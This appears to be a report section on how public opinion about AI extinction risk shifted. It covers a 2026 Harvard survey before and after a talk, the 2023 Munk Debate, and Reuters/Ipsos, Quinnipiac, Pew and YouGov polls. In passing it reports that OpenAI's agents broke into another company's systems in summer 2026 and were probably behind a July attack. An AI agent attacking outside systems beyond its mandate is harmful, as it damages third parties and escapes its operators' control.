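The survey at Harvard in March 2026 tested the effect of a talk, which is much stronger than a headline. About 180 people attended the talk, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions.

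*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. The survey used AI Impacts' question about extinction, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven probability bands, such as 40–60%.

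Most of the audience (54 of 89) chose the same band again, while 29 people chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The minority who moved up were enough to shift the median from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
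| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

The groups started the evening with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The hour's discussion made them more worried than the people who already knew the arguments. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to mean much.

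Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to grow, and it rose to 96%. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The people surveyed had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The second survey came right after the first speaker's side had made its case in person, so some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they weren't persuaded, the result overstates the effect. Nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

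A more evenly matched event moved its audience in the opposite direction. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and that share fell by a few percentage points after the debate. This was a single vote by people who had bought tickets, so it's no better evidence than the Harvard survey. Together, though, the two suggest that a live audience shifts slightly towards whoever argues best. People who have already formed a view hardly change their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with its sceptics in 2023.

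### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

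To see whether this changed opinion, it's safest to compare polls that used identical wording, but few repeated questions cover the right months.

Quinnipiac's polls come closest to comparing opinion before and after the summer's events. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollster describes as "little changed" from its poll of 30 March. But a question about daily life might miss the effect of warnings about extinction, and Quinnipiac's more relevant figure, the 73% who were concerned about human survival, has no earlier result to compare it with.

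In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference between the two is about four. The three-point rise might be real, but it could also be sampling error.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. The share expecting AI's effect on the United States to be negative was 41.9% the first time and 39.5% the second, a difference well within the margin of error. The interviews ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its agents were probably behind the July attack, so they are mainly useful for showing opinion just before the worst of the news. They also show that people's opinions about AI can change quickly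 when something affects them directly. Over the same four months, opposition to building data centres in people's own areas rose from 48.9% to 60.6%.

Some of the largest changes in public opinion came before the summer. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that excitement about AI had fallen in every age group since 2021. It surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, so comparing these results with the next round will help show whether opinion changed after the attack.

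YouGov has the longest series of identically worded polls on extinction, in which it asks people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The second figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs reports the third. Concern fell for about a year and a half after the first rush of warnings that followed ChatGPT. It started to rise again during 2025, when YouGov found more people concerned than in March. The summer may therefore explain some of the high figure for liberals in 2026, but part of the rise had probably already happened. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss the fall and the later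 rise.

The decline also suggests that alarm can fade. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the CAIS statement in the spring of 2023, but by the end of 2024 fewer Americans were worried than before they signed it.

Some evidence points to a faster change in September. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Polls taken during a news story often catch a reaction that doesn't last, so the winter polls will be more informative. These repeated questions don't cover whether people expect a catastrophe within their lifetimes, and the best American figures on that still date from 2023.
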